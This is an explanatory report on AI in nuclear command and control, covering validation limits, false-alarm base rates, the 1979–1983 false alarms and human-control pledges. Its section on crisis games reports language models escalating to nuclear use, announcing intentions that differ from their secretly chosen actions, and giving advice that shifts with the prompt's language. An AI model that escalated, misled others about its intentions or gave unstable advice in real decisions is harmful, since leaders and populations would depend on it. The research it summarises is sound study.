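American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, suggests most of the uses of AI in this table.

| Function | What AI could do | What could validate it | What an error could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force management: staffing, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces | Forecast which parts will fail; flag staff who may be a security risk | Failure records and later investigations | Usually a wasted part or a missile out of service |
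| Planning: preparing and revising plans for nuclear use | Find flight paths for cruise missiles | Terrain data, fuel calculations and test flights, but nothing that shows how an enemy would respond | A faulty plan, though officers have time to find the fault |
| Situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information on forces, targets and events | Combine satellite and radar data into a warning | Missile tests, space launches and records of quiet days, but no real attack | A war started by a false alarm, or no time to respond to a real attack |
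| Decision-making: assessing the situation and consulting on nuclear use | Summarise reports and propose options | Checks on individual facts, but no right answer for the advice | Possibly a nuclear war |
| Force direction: carrying out decisions to launch, stop or disable weapons | Watch networks for intruders; confirm identities | Drills and staged break-ins | An order that never arrives, or one that nobody authorised |

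Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky: mistakes have small consequences, companies already do something similar, people have time to review the output, there is a clear truth to compare it with, the rest of the system can work without the AI, and some other safeguard can limit the damage if the AI fails.

Maintenance forecasting can meet all six. If a program makes 1,000 forecasts a year, testers will have 299 results in less than four months, enough to support a claimed error rate of 1 per cent if every forecast was right. But if technicians replace every part the program flags, nobody learns whether those parts would have failed. To find out, they can test the removed parts on a bench, or first run the program for a trial period without acting on its forecasts.

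An attack warning is also clearly right or wrong, depending on whether missiles arrive, but that is known too late to help. Launch advice, like a battle plan, has no clear right answer to check it against, even afterwards.

Some narrow AI is already in use. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that missile-warning systems use rule-based software to identify a launch and its path, and that people then validate the result. It also describes Pathfinder, which merges data from more than 300 sensors for NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks on North America. Yet Shanahan, writing in the same month, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into nuclear command systems.

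The two accounts seem to differ mainly over what counts as AI. Mishra and Reiner count fixed rules, which always give the same output for the same input. Engineers cannot read a trained neural network the way they can read such rules, so a good record with rule-based warning systems is little evidence for replacing them with machine learning.

The Pentagon does not appear to be hurrying to put AI into nuclear command systems. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work, although efforts to use AI to protect nuclear networks from cyber-attack continued. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is more worried, warning in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) that integration has begun without the safety frameworks to manage it.

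### Why warning and advice are the hardest to validate

Singer (2026) points out in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that there is no training data for fighting a nuclear war. Developers can record missile tests and space launches, which show what one rocket looks like, but they have to simulate hundreds of rockets rising together while an enemy jams radars and attacks satellites. No one can compare that simulation with the real event.

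Testers cannot stage a realistic trial of the whole system either. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many ordinary military networks feed into them. Shanahan says no current model or simulation can capture all of this in a real crisis. Exercises help, but officers usually know the missiles on their screens are not real. Drills are therefore weak evidence of how much automation bias officers would show if they thought they had minutes to live.

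The United States is modernising its nuclear command systems, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). New satellites and computers produce different data, so decades of records from the old sensors may not show how a model will behave with the new ones. Because the systems are secret, outside researchers also cannot examine them or their failures, as they often can after an airliner crashes.

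Singer puts the traditional window for verifying an attack and choosing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. He expects missiles that manoeuvre around sensors to cut it to less than ten. If officers need six minutes to compare an alert with the raw radar data, they have time to do so in the traditional window but may not in the shorter one.

AI could give some of that time back by processing the data faster. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, has said it will use AI to "enable and accelerate" human decisions. The minutes saved make a mistake less likely if leaders use them to check the warning, but not if they launch sooner.

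### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when attacks are rare enough. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of an attack on any given day. The detector catches 99.9 per cent of attacks, and on a day without one it has a one-in-10,000 chance of raising a false alarm, which works out at about one false alarm every 27 years. If it sounds today, the probability that the attack is real is:

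(0.000001 × 0.999) / (0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.01

If a detector faced about 100 attacks and gave about 10,000 false alarms over 100 million days, only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. Catching every attack would hardly change that figure. Making false alarms ten times rarer would raise it to 9 per cent.

A second sensor can help far more. If it is equally good and completely independent, both will sound falsely on only one day in 100 million, and an attack is 99 per cent likely when both sound. But if leaders require both alarms, the chance of missing a real attack rises slightly, from 0.1 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

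Most of that gain disappears if the sensors can be wrong for the same reason.

| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats | Chance that the attack is real if both sound |
|---:|---:|
| 0.01% (independent) | 99% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 100% | 1% |

Testing cannot establish which row applies. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the second sensor repeats at most 1 per cent of the first one's false alarms, testers would need to observe 299 false alarms from the first sensor, with the second silent each time. If the first sensor gives one false alarm every 27 years, that would take more than 8,000 years. Testers would need 82 years without a false alarm even to show that a single detector's false-alarm rate is as low as one day in 10,000.

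Engineers have to rely on the design instead. A satellite detects the heat of a rocket's engine, while a ground radar detects the missile itself, so sunlight might fool the satellite but not the radar. But the radar can detect the missile only after it has risen above the horizon, so waiting for confirmation uses up part of the time available. Merging sensor data in one program can also undo the sensors' independence, because a single fault in the program can corrupt the whole picture, even if the data comes from 300 sensors.

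The 1 per cent figure also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. In a crisis, a leader might put the chance of an attack that day at one in 1,000. The same alarm would then be 91 per cent likely to be real. If the crisis also made false alarms ten times more common, because forces on both sides were moving in unusual ways, the figure would be 50 per cent. The starting estimate of one in 1,000 is a judgement about what the enemy intends, and sensor data cannot supply it.

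### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training tape into an operational computer. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made American displays show numbers of incoming missiles that changed in no sensible pattern. Once again, the sensors had detected no missiles.

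In the third case, in September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket launches and reported a handful of American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and did not report it as an attack (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). Petrov thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and ground radars did not confirm the launches.

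In each case, people looked at evidence from outside the part that had failed. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the warning data in 1979 would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains what the sensors would show in one. That depends on which data the AI received. A program that received only the computer's output would have made this mistake, but one with its own connection to the satellites and radars might have detected that they showed no attack. Petrov's reasoning about the size of the attack would be harder to reproduce, because it was based on what he thought American leaders would do rather than on a pattern in the data.

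The American alarms came only seven months apart, so assuming one false alarm every 27 years may be optimistic. The three cases also cannot show how reliably people catch false alarms, because a missed one might have started a nuclear war that left nobody to record it.

### Crisis games played by language models

Researchers have had language models play leaders in simulated crises to learn how AI might behave in a nuclear one. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave one model at a time control of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. The models could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. They ran each of three scenarios ten times with each of five models.

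GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear actions made up about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of all actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, but GPT-3.5 still averaged 1.2 per game in the scenario without an initial conflict. The share was about 7 per cent for a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. All five models are now obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues described the work as a proof of concept.

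*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models in longer contests between two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players predicted what the other would do, announced an intention, and then secretly chose an action that could differ from it. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No player chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

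A player reached all-out nuclear war only three times in the tournament, though news coverage of the 95 per cent figure made it sound as if the models nearly always started one. Gemini chose it in one case, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, which a rule that simulates accidents turned into all-out war.

The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action on a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Civilian deaths did not affect who won. Time limits also seemed to matter. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the two effects.

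*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates by asking single questions instead of running games. Eight models answered 9,514 multiple-choice prompts five times each. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers and a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent.

These results differ partly because the studies count different things. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each. If every choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of the games would include at least one nuclear use. Differences in rules, scenarios and models probably explain the rest of the gap.

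The answers were also unstable. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, and on 24 per cent the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States in the same situations. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because real countries have different nuclear policies.

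*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that the language of a prompt could decide whether a model launched a nuclear strike. The models advised a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent without risk of retaliation. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, while an instruction to reason only in Japanese resulted in a rate of 37 per cent. Most of the other models launched nearly every time in any language.

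These games are weak evidence of how often a real command system would recommend a launch. The scenarios are artificial, the players have no staff or allies to consult, and a military tool would have its own instructions and safeguards. Touchent presented the task as a board game partly because several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, so they could not tell whether the models were more or less aggressive than people.

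The games are more useful for detecting unreliable advice. A tester doesn't need to know the right answer to see that advice should not change because someone asked twice or switched languages. But consistency is only a minimum requirement. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini gave the most consistent answers to the crisis prompts and also chose nuclear use most often.

### Promises of human control

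In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is not binding and doesn't mention the warnings and advice that lead up to the decision. According to Jensen and colleagues, Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have also made some commitment to human control, leaving Israel and North Korea as the only nuclear-armed states without one.

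The American pledge covers more, promising a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. Lin finds it unclear whether this includes assessing warning data. The word "informing" suggests it should, but a fully automated chain that ended with a recommendation to the president might still satisfy the wording. He also thinks other countries could not verify such promises, because inspectors cannot tell from the outside what a computer is doing.

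In June 2026, President Trump's Memorandum 11 replaced Biden's memorandum on AI in national security, raising the question of whether the American pledge still stood. Much of the pledge does not depend on Biden's memorandum. According to Singer, Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. A president cannot repeal a law by memorandum. Strategic Command also repeated the full pledge to Congress in March 2025, after Trump had taken office.

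A more specific rule may have lapsed. The framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from these decisions, and it is unclear whether any new rule repeats that ban. The new memorandum orders the Pentagon to make its AI systems controllable and accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026). Those requirements are useful but less specific than a ban on a particular nuclear use.

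### Indirect influence

Singer expects leaders to keep control whatever the rules say. He argues that politicians rarely doubt their own judgement and would not hand the most important decision of their lives to a machine. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. Armies also want AI for finding and striking moving targets, he says, whereas nuclear weapons mostly have large targets chosen in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions. The study is weak evidence, because China would be unlikely to advertise such a project. The argument about leaders' incentives is stronger.

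A leader can keep the final decision and still depend on machines for all their information about the situation. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"?*, worry that the human role could shrink to endorsing outputs that the leader can neither understand nor check. They also expect intelligence agencies to build separate AI tools. The United States has 18 of them, so a president might receive conflicting AI assessments during a crisis.

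Agreement among the agencies could be more dangerous than disagreement if their reports came from the same model. Shanahan is particularly concerned that leaders may not know AI was involved. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

The base-rate example shows how much influence a system outside nuclear command could have. Suppose an AI-written intelligence summary wrongly convinces a president that the chance of an attack today is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. The same alarm then looks 91 per cent likely to be real instead of 1 per cent, although the warning system has not changed. Keating cites a CNN report from September 2026 that linked US military AI to false intelligence about a Chinese ship during the war with Iran. Whatever the details of that incident, tools like these can affect how one nuclear power sees another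 without being connected to nuclear weapons.

Singer would accept much of this, and he also warns that deepfakes, faulty analysis and faster weapons could lead people to start a nuclear war by mistake. He and Shanahan disagree more about what researchers should study than about the danger. Singer thinks researchers spend too much effort on machines that launch missiles, while Shanahan wants them to trace how AI in ordinary military systems could affect nuclear decisions.

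Accurate AI can also raise the risk. Missile submarines deter attack because an enemy can't find them all, so software that reliably located them would tempt one side to strike first and the other to launch early. Lin gives another example, an AI system with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also served nuclear forces, the other side might think a nuclear attack was beginning, even though every satellite hit would count as a success in a test of the system.

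Some uses of AI could make nuclear weapons safer. Lin suggests using it to help control access to them, for example by recognising how an authorised person walks. It could also sort through the records of people with nuclear duties and refer worrying changes to a human reviewer. Shanahan sees possible benefits in early warning, weapon safety and the verification of arms agreements. A warning tool would be safest if it looked for reasons to doubt an alarm and the existing sensors and staff could still work without it. Even then, it would need careful testing, because wrongly dismissing a real attack could leave leaders without time to respond.

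The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to carry out a new fail-safe review that takes AI into account. Such a review could trace a false report from the tool that produced it to the president's briefing, and look for the points where someone could still check it against independent evidence.

Missiles in fixed silos create much of the pressure on a leader to decide within minutes, because an attack could destroy them before they launch. Lin notes that a country without such missiles would have less reason to launch on warning, though he takes no position on whether the United States should give them up. A country that could wait for the first explosion before responding would be far safer from a false alarm, even if its detector never improved.
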